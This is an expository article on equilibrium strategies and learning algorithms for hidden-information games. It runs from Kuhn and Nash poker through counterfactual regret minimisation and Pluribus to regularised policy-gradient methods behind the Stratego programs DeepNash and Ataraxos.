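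Most of the decisions are obvious. Nobody should call with the Jack or fold the King. Player 1 should pass with the Queen, because if they bet, an opponent with the Jack would fold and only one with the King would call. If they pass, an opponent with the Jack may bluff. After a pass, Player 2 should likewise pass with the Queen but bet with the King. Kuhn found all the equilibrium probabilities for the remaining five choices.

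| Decision | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Player 1 bets the Jack | *a*, anything from 0 to 1/3 |
| Player 1 bets the King | 3*a* |
| Player 1, having passed with the Queen, calls a bet | *a* + 1/3 |
| Player 2 bets the Jack after a pass | 1/3 |
| Player 2 calls a bet with the Queen | 1/3 |

The indifference principle explains these numbers. When Player 2 holds the Queen and Player 1 bets, the pot contains two antes and the bet, so a call risks one chip to win three. Player 2 is therefore indifferent between calling and folding if one bet in four is a bluff. Since Player 1 is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King, Player 1 must bet the King three times as often as the Jack. The probability of betting the King, 3*a*, cannot exceed 1, so *a* cannot exceed 1/3.

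In general, if the pot is *P* and the bet is *B*, the share of bluffs among the bets must be *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). This is one quarter for a pot of 2 and a bet of 1, and one third when the bet is as large as the pot. The same calculation applies to Player 2's bets after a pass. Player 2 always bets the King and bets the Jack a third of the time, so one bet in four is again a bluff.

Calling frequencies depend on what a bluff can gain. A Jack that passes loses one chip. Compared with passing, a successful bluff gains two chips and a failed one loses one more, so the bluffer is indifferent when a bluff succeeds a third of the time. Player 2 must therefore call two thirds of the time overall. Player 2 holds the King half of the time and always calls with it, so the Queen must call a third of the time. If Player 1 often bets the King, a pass becomes a sign of weakness, and Player 1's Queen must call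 more often to discourage Player 2's bluffs. This is why *a* appears in its calling probability.

Player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Since Player 2's frequencies leave Player 1 indifferent among the remaining choices, this is easiest to check by assuming that Player 1 always passes and then calls only with the King. Over the six possible deals, the Jack loses 1 twice. The Queen loses 1 to the King and wins an average of 1/3 from the Jack, and the King wins 1 from the Queen and an average of 4/3 from the Jack. These results sum to −1/3, and dividing by the six deals gives −1/18.

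A Player 1 who always bets the King and never bluffs with the Jack loses at least 1/9 per hand to a well-prepared opponent, however well they play the Queen. The best deterministic strategy loses 1/6 per hand, three times as much as equilibrium play.

But players do not always need to randomise when cards are hidden. Kuhn also varied the size of the bet, and when it is twice the ante, the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium with a value of zero. Player 1 always passes, and Player 2 bets only with the King. Bluffing with the Jack risks two chips to win two, and the opponent holds the King half the time, so the bluff gains nothing on average even if the Queen always folds.

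### Nash's three-man game

Nash also illustrated his theorem with poker in the 1951 paper that contains his second proof. Three players ante two chips each and draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low. Each in turn may open the betting with two chips, and once somebody has opened, the others may call or fold. If nobody opens, they take back their antes. Otherwise, the players with the best hands among those who bet share the pot.

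Nash showed that this game has only one equilibrium.

| | Opens with a high card | Bluffs with a low card | Average result per hand, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.308 | never | −0.147 |
| Player 2 | 0.826 | 0.044 | −0.096 |
| Player 3 | always | 0.635 | +0.243 |

Player 3 bluffs far more than the others. If both opponents have passed, a bluff wins their four chips when both hold low cards and loses four when either holds a high one, so it must succeed half the time to break even. Player 1 passes with most high cards in order to call later, which poker players call sandbagging. After passing, Player 1 has a high card 41 per cent of the time, and Player 2 has one 15 per cent of the time. The chance that both hold low cards is therefore 0.59 × 0.85, or about one half.

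### One plan at the start or a draw at each decision

The tables above give a probability for each decision, whereas the mixed strategies in Nash's theorem give a probability for each complete plan, and there can be far more plans than decisions. In Kuhn's game, Player 2 has six decisions but 64 plans. For a version of the three-man game with any ratio of ante to bet, Nash and Shapley's *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* counts 81, 100 and 256 plans for the three players, and replaces them with eight probabilities per player.

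Kuhn's 1953 theorem justifies this. Foo and Schipper (2025) state it in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*: every mixed strategy has an equivalent strategy that randomises separately at each decision if and only if the game has *perfect recall*. A game has perfect recall if players remember everything they knew and did at their earlier moves. Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to every position in the game with the same probability, whatever the opponents do.

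To convert a mixed strategy, take all the plans that could bring the player to a given decision and add up the probabilities of those that choose a particular action there. That action's share of the total is its probability. Kuhn's solutions for Player 1 include these two mixtures:

- With probability 1/3, always pass and fold the Queen. With probability 1/2, bet the King and call with the Queen. With probability 1/6, bluff with the Jack, pass with the King and fold the Queen.
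- With probability 1/2, always pass and fold the Queen. With probability 1/3, bet the King and call with the Queen. With probability 1/6, do both and also bluff with the Jack.

Each mixture bets the Jack 1/6 of the time, bets the King half of the time and calls with the Queen half of the time, so no opponent could tell them apart. Kuhn listed twelve such basic solutions for Player 1, and when they are written as probabilities for each decision, they all lie on the single line described by *a*.

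Without perfect recall, the conversion can fail. For example, a player might have to choose heads or tails twice, forget the first choice before making the second, and win only if the choices match and the opponent has not guessed them. Before play, the player can pick two heads or two tails with equal probability. The choices then always match, and the opponent does not know which pair was picked. Two separate fair coin tosses match only half the time. Nash and Shapley met the same difficulty when two of their three players formed a team. The team must act for its second member without knowing the first member's card, so it has in effect forgotten that card. The best strategy for Players 1 and 3 as a team requires a shared random draw, with probabilities 8/11 and 3/11, before play begins.

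### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A learning program for poker can therefore keep a separate mix for every decision. Most programs adjust these mixes with regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. It makes each action's probability proportional to its total regret so far and counts negative totals as zero.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. A player who plays rock against paper loses a point. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2, and the player next chooses them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player then plays scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

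In a game with many decisions, the value of an action depends on hidden cards and on what all the players do later. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to run regret matching separately at each decision. The method, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), repeats the following steps.

1. For each decision and each action, compute the *counterfactual value*. For every hidden deal that fits what the player knows, multiply the probability that chance and the opponents bring the game to this point by the payoff expected after the action, and add up the results.
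2. Subtract the value of the current mix from the value of each action, and add the difference to the action's total regret.
3. Set the new mix by regret matching, or choose evenly if no total is positive.
4. Add the mix just used to a running sum for that decision, weighted by the player's own probability of getting there. At the end, divide the sum by the total weight to obtain the average strategy.

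The counterfactual value leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision, because otherwise a player who had stopped making some earlier move would learn nothing about what could follow from it. The average strategy uses this probability to weight each round's strategy at the decision. Averaging amounts to picking one of the past rounds at random and playing its strategy throughout, and the weights convert that mixed strategy into a mix of actions at each decision, as in Kuhn's theorem.

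Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets at each decision. These regrets shrink at least as fast as 1/√*T* over *T* rounds, so the overall regret does too. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies therefore approach equilibrium, as they do for other no-regret learners.

### A hundred rounds of Kuhn poker

In this example, one learner chooses how often Player 1 bluffs with the Jack, and the other chooses how often Player 2 calls with the Queen. The rest of the game stays fixed at the equilibrium with *a* = 1/3, in which Player 1 always bets the King. Both learners start by choosing each of their two options with probability 1/2.

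Player 1 holds the Jack against the Queen in one deal out of six, and against the King in another. Passing loses one chip either way, so passing has a counterfactual value of −2/6. Betting loses two chips against the King. Against the Queen, it loses two or wins one with equal probability, an average of −½. Betting is therefore worth −2.5/6, and an even mix of the two is worth −2.25/6. The regret is +1/24 for passing and −1/24 for betting, so Player 1 never bluffs in the next round.

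Player 2, holding the Queen, faces a bet from the King with probability 1/6 and from the Jack with probability 1/12, because the Jack bets only half the time. Calling is worth −2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/12 = −1/6. Folding is worth −1/4, because it loses one chip in either case. The regret for calling is +1/24, so Player 2 always calls in the next round.

Repeating these calculations for a hundred rounds, with both players updating at the same time, gives the following probabilities. At equilibrium, both are 1/3.

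| Round | Jack bets, this round | Jack bets, average so far | Queen calls, this round | Queen calls, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.31 |

The current strategies never stop swinging between 0 and 1, and by round 1,000 a full cycle takes over 200 rounds. But both averages stay within about 0.03 of one third from round 1,000, and within about 0.01 from round 10,000.

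If the program stopped after round 50 and kept its current strategy, Player 1 would bluff with every Jack. An opponent who always called with the Queen would then win 5/18 of a chip per hand, five times the equilibrium amount. Neller and Lanctot call the strategies from individual rounds "highly erratic", and say that the most common misunderstanding about CFR is expecting the final strategy, rather than the average, to converge.

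### Averaging without a table

When strategies are stored in a table, keeping their average takes one additional number for each action at each decision. A neural network computes its strategy from parameters that all decisions share, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not in general give the average of their strategies. Storing every past network takes a lot of memory, so *Deep CFR*, a version of the method for neural networks, trains an additional network to imitate the past strategies. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* that this introduces further errors.

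*Fictitious self-play* adapts fictitious play, in which each player responds to the others' average past behaviour. In the neural version that Johannes Heinrich and David Silver published in 2016, each agent has two networks. One uses Q-learning to find a best response to the opponents. The other approximates the average of the agent's past best responses by learning to imitate them, using a memory that gives early and late ones an equal chance of being kept. During training, agents mostly play the average and sometimes the best response. Q-learning tends to pick a single best action, but the agent can still learn a mixed strategy because the imitating network averages over past responses. In Leduc poker, the agents approached equilibrium, whereas standard reinforcement-learning methods diverged.

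*Policy-space response oracles*, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid averaging. The method keeps a population of fixed policies and plays them against one another to fill in a payoff table. It then solves the table as a small game to get a probability for each policy. Next it trains a new policy to beat opponents drawn from this mixture, adds it to the population and repeats the process.

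For example, in rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the game between rock and paper is always paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is one third each, no new policy can beat it, and the process stops. Every member is deterministic, but an agent that draws one of them before each game plays a mixed strategy in the strict sense. By Kuhn's theorem, this is as good as randomising at every decision if the agent has perfect recall. However, the mixture may be poor until the population is nearly complete. In this example, always paper is as exploitable as always rock, and only the third policy brings any improvement. A large game may need a very large population.

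### From limit poker to six players

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to *heads-up limit Texas hold'em*, a two-player game with bets of fixed size. The full game has about 10¹⁸ states, so they grouped similar hands together and solved a simplified version with 1.6 × 10¹² states, a hundred times more than anyone had managed before. In less than 14 days on four processors, CFR produced a strategy that would lose only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to a perfect opponent in the simplified game. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. An opponent could win more in the full game, where hands that the program treats alike may differ.

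In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta removed that limitation with Cepheus, which computed a strategy for the full game on 4,800 processors in 68 days. A perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Cepheus used *CFR+*, which resets negative total regrets to zero after every round. In the Kuhn example, the Jack's total regret for betting had sunk so low by round 66 that it needed 22 more rounds to become positive, although betting was the better action in every one of them. With a floor at zero, the learner could have responded at once.

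In *no-limit* poker, players choose the size of their bets, which makes the game much larger still. The tutorial *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Poker AI* reports that in 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand against four professionals over about 120,000 hands. It combined a strategy computed in advance with further calculation during play.

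Calculating during play is harder when information is hidden. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses in secret before the other. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will mix evenly calculates that all three actions are worth zero. It may then choose rock every time, although an opponent who noticed would switch to paper. In the calculations of their next program, Pluribus, each player can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, so an unbalanced strategy scores poorly. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before it plays the one it has.

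Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. A form of CFR computed its basic strategy through self-play in eight days on one server, which cost about $144. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. When five copies of it played against one professional, it won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant, but the size of the margins is uncertain.

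### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, but this guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

One reason is that players may aim at different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any equal spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and takes a place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

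Another reason is that one player can help another at a third's expense. Nash and Shapley found this in three-man poker when the ante is about 1.04 times the bet. Player 2 can then open more often without losing anything, and the three players remain at an equilibrium. But Player 1's average loss rises from 0.0755 to 0.0826 antes per hand, and Player 3 gains the difference. Deliberate collusion does more damage. When the ante equals the bet, Player 3 expects to win 0.121 antes at equilibrium, but only 0.016 if the other two collude.

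CFR's guarantee that the average approaches equilibrium also holds only for two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed only to beat strong human players consistently. Their program, Pluribus, did so without adapting its strategy to its opponents, which is good evidence that self-play and search can work without the guarantee. But this evidence comes from one game, played by people who were not colluding, and it does not establish an upper limit on how much a specially prepared group of opponents could win from Pluribus.

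### Strategies that converge without averaging

In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) describe CFR with the zero floor as still "the workhorse" for solving large games with hidden information. Learning is usually 10 to 100 times faster when the players update in turn, each responding to the other's newest strategy, than when both update at once. This speedup has no theoretical explanation yet. Many researchers assumed that alternation works like the optimistic methods, which predict the opponent's next move. Li and Huang tested this on a family of small games by giving an optimistic learner the same information as an alternating one. The optimistic learner's average strategies ended up between 5 and 154 times further from equilibrium than the alternating learner's. The difference was that the alternating learner added the new information to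 its permanent regret totals, while the optimistic one used it for a single prediction and then discarded it.

The current strategies can still cycle under alternation, so an average is still needed. Several recent variants of regret matching do converge in their last iterate. Ren and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, which they update as learning proceeds. With the penalty, the problem has a single solution that the learner moves towards. They prove that the last strategy converges in two-player zero-sum games, including those with hidden information. Earlier versions of this approach depended heavily on hand-tuned settings and could stall or oscillate, so theirs adjusts the settings during training.

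Other work keeps the original game and changes the learning rule. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) gives the first proof that a form of CFR can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. It also shows that the best single strategy found in *T* rounds, which is not necessarily the last, approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√*T*. The proof requires a game with an equilibrium that reaches every decision with positive probability. In Kuhn's game, the equilibria with *a* strictly between 0 and 1/3 do this, but in many games good players avoid some positions altogether.

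Two papers from late 2026 address the last strategy itself. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) analyses why its distance from equilibrium can shrink by a roughly constant factor each round, which earlier researchers had seen in experiments but could not prove. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) obtains this rate for a variant that evaluates the payoffs once per round, whereas extragradient methods do so twice.

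These rules still need regrets for each decision, and in very large games a neural network has to produce the policy directly. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that policy-gradient methods made for single agents also cycle in games with hidden information, and that the successful remedy has been to penalise departures from a reference policy.

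## Stratego: training that rewards randomness

The strongest poker programs keep a running total of regrets for every decision and use it to compute how often to choose each action. Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent, has far too many decisions for that. Stratego programs instead train a neural network by self-play, but plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies without settling, as the gradient learners do in matching pennies. Changing the training objective to reward unpredictable play solved this problem.

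### Hidden armies

Each player secretly places 40 pieces on the four nearest rows, and the players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both leave. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag, which cannot move and usually stands behind Bombs. The weakest moving piece, the Spy, can capture the strongest, the 10, but only if the Spy attacks.

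A player who always put the Flag in the same corner would soon lose it to anyone who had watched a few of their games. Being predictable is just as harmful later in the game. A piece chasing an enemy 8 may be the 10 or a Scout (rank 2) moved as a bluff, and the bluff works only if the opponent finds both plausible.

In Stratego, each player can arrange their pieces in about 1.4 × 10³³ ways, so a game can start in about 2 × 10⁶⁶ ways. Poker programs that calculate during play can consider each of the 1,326 hands a Texas hold'em player might hold, but they could not consider every Stratego arrangement. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the other poker methods fail too. Tables of regrets have handled about 10¹⁴ decisions, while Stratego's game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. Averaging the strategies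 of past networks uses extra memory or loses accuracy, as it does in poker. Minimising exploitability directly requires computing a best response to the current policy, which is intractable in Stratego. A Stratego program therefore needs a training method whose final policy is good without averaging.

Policy gradient scales to games of this size but is unstable in self-play on its own. If most Flags are on the left, attacks there work best and become more common, so Flags move to the right and the attacks follow. As in matching pennies, nothing moves the learner toward a balanced mix. Teams training agents for the video games StarCraft and Dota stabilised training by using past versions of the agent as opponents, hand-designed rewards or records of human play. Perolat and colleagues consider these tricks useful but hard to tune and hard to transfer to new games.

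### A bonus for randomness

The simplest remedy with a theory behind it is an *entropy bonus*. The entropy of a policy π is H(π) = −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*), where the sum runs over the available actions. It is zero for a deterministic policy and highest for one that chooses evenly among all actions. The learner maximises

expected reward + α H(π)

where the weight α sets how much randomness is worth.

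In matching pennies the bonus turns the circle into an inward spiral. Let *p* and *q* again be the two players' probabilities of heads, with *x* = *p* − ½ and *y* = *q* − ½. The slope of the matcher's entropy is −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which pushes *p* down when it is above one half and up when it is below. With infinitely small steps, *x* changes at the rate 4*y* − α ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *y* at the rate −4*x* − α ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). In the rate of change of *x*² + *y*², the payoff terms cancel as they did before, leaving

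−2α [*x* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *y* ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))]

Each product in the brackets is positive unless that player is exactly at one half, so the distance from the equilibrium keeps falling. Near the equilibrium, it falls like e^(−4α*t*) with time *t*. The bonus causes this because its slope depends on the learner's own mix, unlike the payoff's slope.

A real program takes steps of some size *h*, and the steps have to suit the bonus. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance by

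√((1 − 4α*h*)² + 16*h*²)

With *h* = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this is 0.89, so the learners spiral inward quickly. With the same step and α = 0.1, it is 1.04, and they still spiral outward. For small α, they spiral inward only if *h* is below about α/2, so a weak bonus works only with small steps.

### What the bonus costs

The bonus does not change the equilibrium of matching pennies, which is already the most random policy possible, but it does change the equilibrium of most games. In the following zero-sum game, for example, the row player receives these amounts from the column player.

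| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row plays 2** | −1 | 1 |

Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the row and column players choose action 1. Action 1 earns the row player 5*q* − 2 more than action 2, and it earns the column player 2 − 5*p* more. Both differences are zero at *p* = *q* = 0.4, which is the only equilibrium. There, the row player wins 0.2 per round on average.

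With an entropy bonus, a player's best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(payoff/α). The learners can therefore rest only where

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (5*q* − 2)/α
ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = (2 − 5*p*)/α

For α = 1, the solution is *p* = 0.489 and *q* = 0.391. The bonus moves the row player most of the way to a 50/50 mix. The column player, who loses 2 when both choose action 1, then chooses it slightly less often than at equilibrium. For α = 0.2, the solution is *p* = 0.418 and *q* = 0.387.

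Policies that respond to one another in this smoothed way form a *quantal response equilibrium*. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people who make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones. In game-playing programs it is a side effect of the bonus. At (0.489, 0.391), a column player who always chose action 2 would hold the row player to 0.023 per round instead of 0.2, so the row player's exploitability is 0.177, hardly better than the 0.2 of a player who flips a fair coin.

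### Limiting the size of each step

The obvious response is to make α small. Because a small α needs small steps, progress then becomes slow. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, controls the bonus and the steps together. It measures the distance between two policies by the *KL divergence*, KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)), which is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ. At each step the learner moves to the policy π that maximises

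Σ π(*a*) Q(*a*) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/*h*) KL(π, current policy)

Here Q(*a*) is the Q-value of action *a* against the opponent's current play, and ρ is a fixed reference policy called the *magnet*. If the magnet gives every action equal probability, the second term equals the entropy bonus up to a constant. The third term penalises large steps. It is zero once the policy stops changing, so it does not affect which policy the learner settles on.

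The solution has a simple form. The new probability of action *a* is proportional to

[π(*a*) ρ(*a*)^(α*h*) e^(*h*Q(*a*))]^(1/(1 + α*h*))

where π(*a*) is the current probability. With α = 0 this is the multiplicative-weights rule, which spirals outward in matching pennies. With a positive α, each update also pulls the policy a little toward the magnet.

Sokota and colleagues proved that in a two-player zero-sum game where each player makes one decision, this process converges to the quantal response equilibrium if *h* is at most α/*L*², where *L* is the size of the largest payoff. The KL divergence between that equilibrium and the current policies shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + α*h* per step. In the example *L* is 2, so the largest step allowed is α/4. For three weights, the table gives the resting point, each player's exploitability there, and roughly how many steps of that size bring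 the players' probabilities a hundred times closer to it.

| Weight α | Resting point (*p*, *q*) | Exploitability, row | Exploitability, column | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.489, 0.391) | 0.177 | 0.018 | 26 |
| 0.2 | (0.418, 0.387) | 0.037 | 0.026 | 565 |
| 0.05 | (0.404, 0.396) | 0.008 | 0.008 | about 9,000 |

Cutting the weight by a factor of four requires about sixteen times as many steps. It therefore makes sense to start with a large weight and large steps, which quickly bring the policy close to a crude solution, and to shrink both during training. Sokota and colleagues tried this on four small games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. The last iterate kept approaching the Nash equilibrium about as fast as the average strategy of counterfactual regret minimisation, although CFR+ was faster than both.

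### Moving the reference

The second way to reach the true equilibrium keeps the penalty strong and moves the reference. *Regularised Nash Dynamics*, the method of Perolat and colleagues, does this in rounds. It starts from any reference policies that give every action some probability. It then changes each player's reward to

reward − α ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) + α ln(π′(*a′*)/ρ′(*a′*))

where π and ρ are the player's current and reference policies, *a* is the action taken, and the primes mark the opponent's. The first added term charges the player for using an action more often than the reference does. The second passes on to the player whatever the opponent is charged, which keeps the game zero-sum. Averaged over the player's own actions, the charge is α KL(π, ρ).

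The players learn in this altered game until their policies converge to a fixed point. The policies reached in each round become the references for the next. Within a round, the distance to the fixed point falls exponentially at a rate of at least α. From one round to the next, the fixed points approach the Nash equilibrium, because the penalty stops influencing the players' policies only there.

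Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, starting both references at 99.9 per cent heads, with α = 0.2. In the first round the players settle at 89.6 and 26.3 per cent heads. Solving the next two rounds the same way gives about 47 and 39 per cent, then 48 and 50.

In the game above, with α = 1 and references that start at one half, the resting points of the first four rounds are roughly (0.49, 0.39), (0.43, 0.35), (0.39, 0.37) and (0.38, 0.39), and the eighth is (0.404, 0.400). The eight rounds take 26 steps each, about 200 in total, and the result is less exploitable than the one reached in about 9,000 steps with a fixed reference and a weight of 0.05. A larger α makes each round faster and more stable but keeps its resting point closer to the reference, so more rounds are needed.

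In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Kuhn and Leduc poker with a range of weights. For all three methods they compared, final exploitability was lowest at intermediate weights. With a small weight, training was not stable enough to withstand the noise of sampled games. A large weight moved magnetic mirror descent's resting point away from the equilibrium, but mainly slowed progress for the two methods that move the reference.

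### What the proofs cover

Most of these guarantees concern strategies in a form that neural networks do not use. Sokota and colleagues proved convergence for games with one decision, and for longer games if each player's strategy is in *sequence form*, which lists the probability of every sequence of the player's own actions. A network gives a separate mix of actions at each decision. They also observed convergence in that form on the same four small games, but did not prove it. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) report in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* that a recent proof by Fivos Kalogiannis and Gabriele Farina extends the guarantees to strategies that set a mix at each decision.

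Holeček and Lisý point out that Regularised Nash Dynamics provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet provably reaches only a quantal response equilibrium and so remains exploitable. The proof for Regularised Nash Dynamics assumes that each round is solved exactly, but a network trained on sampled games does not solve rounds exactly.

Yu and colleagues combined the two ideas, using magnetic mirror descent within each round and moving the magnet between rounds. They proved that every round brings the strategies closer to equilibrium, provided that the game has an equilibrium in which every pure strategy has some probability, which many games lack. The version they run on neural networks adds further approximations. They state that it has no guarantee, and no proof covers a network learning Stratego.

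### DeepNash

DeepNash, built by Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, applies Regularised Nash Dynamics with a deep network. The network takes as input the player's own pieces, public information about the opponent's pieces, and the last 40 moves. It outputs probabilities for placing pieces at the start and for moving them later. The program learned only from self-play, and after a fixed number of training steps its current policy became the new reference.

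With the penalty, DeepNash occasionally made plainly bad moves, because a network that converts scores into probabilities in the usual way never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Its developers continued training with a rule that removed very small probabilities, and filtered out remaining mistakes during play.

DeepNash produced billions of different starting arrangements. It nearly always put the Flag on the back row and often surrounded it with Bombs, but sometimes left it without them. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the program, thinks occasionally leaving the Flag unprotected is good play because it makes the endgame harder for the opponent. In one published position, the policy divides its probability among three moves and never captures an enemy 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would reveal the 9. In another game, it chased an 8 with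 a Scout, and the opponent mistook the Scout for the 10 and lost the Spy trying to capture it.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online games platform, which put it third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight earlier programs, though it had not trained against any of them.

These results were weaker than they looked. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where players knew this, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked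 players who faced it beat it.

### Ordinary policy gradients

Until recently, many researchers assumed that standard policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information. The 2022 paper by Sokota and colleagues gave some evidence for this. It compared magnetic mirror descent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method that clips each update to limit how far the policy moves. In small versions of two board games with hidden moves, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a trained challenger won less and less against magnetic mirror descent as training went on, but not reliably less against PPO. However, Sokota and colleagues had tuned the penalty and step size of their own method and left PPO at its default settings.

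Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five large games, so the results don't depend on whether a trained challenger was good enough. Over more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play, populations of policies and counterfactual regret did not outperform generic policy gradients. This weakens the case for a decade of work on specialised algorithms, at least for games of that size. The successful policy gradient methods include a regularising term, so the result does not show that the unmodified gradient converges in matching pennies.

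Regularised Nash Dynamics also did worse than policy gradients in that study. To find out why, Yu and colleagues changed the update rule used within each round, replacing DeepNash's Neural Replicator Dynamics with the more common PPO and keeping the rest. The method then did worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker but much better in larger games, where it nearly matched their own. In large games, the weak point seems to have been the update rule rather than the moving reference.

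### Ataraxos

The strongest evidence that a simple regulariser is enough comes from Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues first posted in November 2025. Ataraxos has one network that places the pieces and another that moves them. Training gives the first an entropy bonus and penalises the second for diverging from a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. It also penalises both networks for diverging far from the policy that generated the latest games, as in magnetic mirror descent, and PPO's clipping limits their updates further.

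The main innovation is shrinking the penalty and the updates together during training. At iteration *n*, the weight of the move network's penalty is 0.05/*n*^0.3. Its learning rate, which scales the size of the updates, is 0.5/*n*^1.1 but never above 0.0001 or below 0.000005. Over about 42,000 iterations, the weight falls from 0.05 to 0.002. The learning rate stays at its upper limit for the first 2,300 iterations and reaches its lower limit at about iteration 35,000.

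Sokota and colleagues compare the policy's randomness to an energy reserve. When they reduced the penalty too slowly, the program stayed weak. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, but its entropy collapsed, after which it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit. Ablations with three training runs each confirm that the two schedules matter. The researchers did not retune the other settings after removing a component, so the ablations show how much the finished design relies on each schedule, but not how good a different design might be.

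Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week, and another network took four processors for four days, at a total cost of less than $8,000. The same researchers estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos also trained on far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

Before each move in a match, Ataraxos improves its policy for the current position. The additional network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 short continuations, then applies one magnetic mirror descent update to the mix for that move only. The penalties matter here as well. The results below are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

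| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search, move drawn directly from the network | 2,095 |
| Search with both penalties | 2,218 |
| Search without the penalty toward the random reference | 2,174 |
| Search without the penalty toward the network's own policy | 1,733 |

Without the last penalty, the search finds moves that succeed against the network's own style of play but fail against other opponents, which makes the program far weaker than it is with no search.

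Kubicek and colleagues studied this danger in smaller games. In matching pennies with altered payoffs, every mix scores equally well in a search that assumes the opponent plays the equilibrium, so small errors can push the search to an exploitable pure strategy. A fixed reference kept the search near the equilibrium, but when the reference moved, as it does in training, the policy drifted to an exploitable best response. They also found that longer searches beat single-step ones in Battleship and other large games, although they tested a version of the single-step method on their own networks, not Ataraxos itself.

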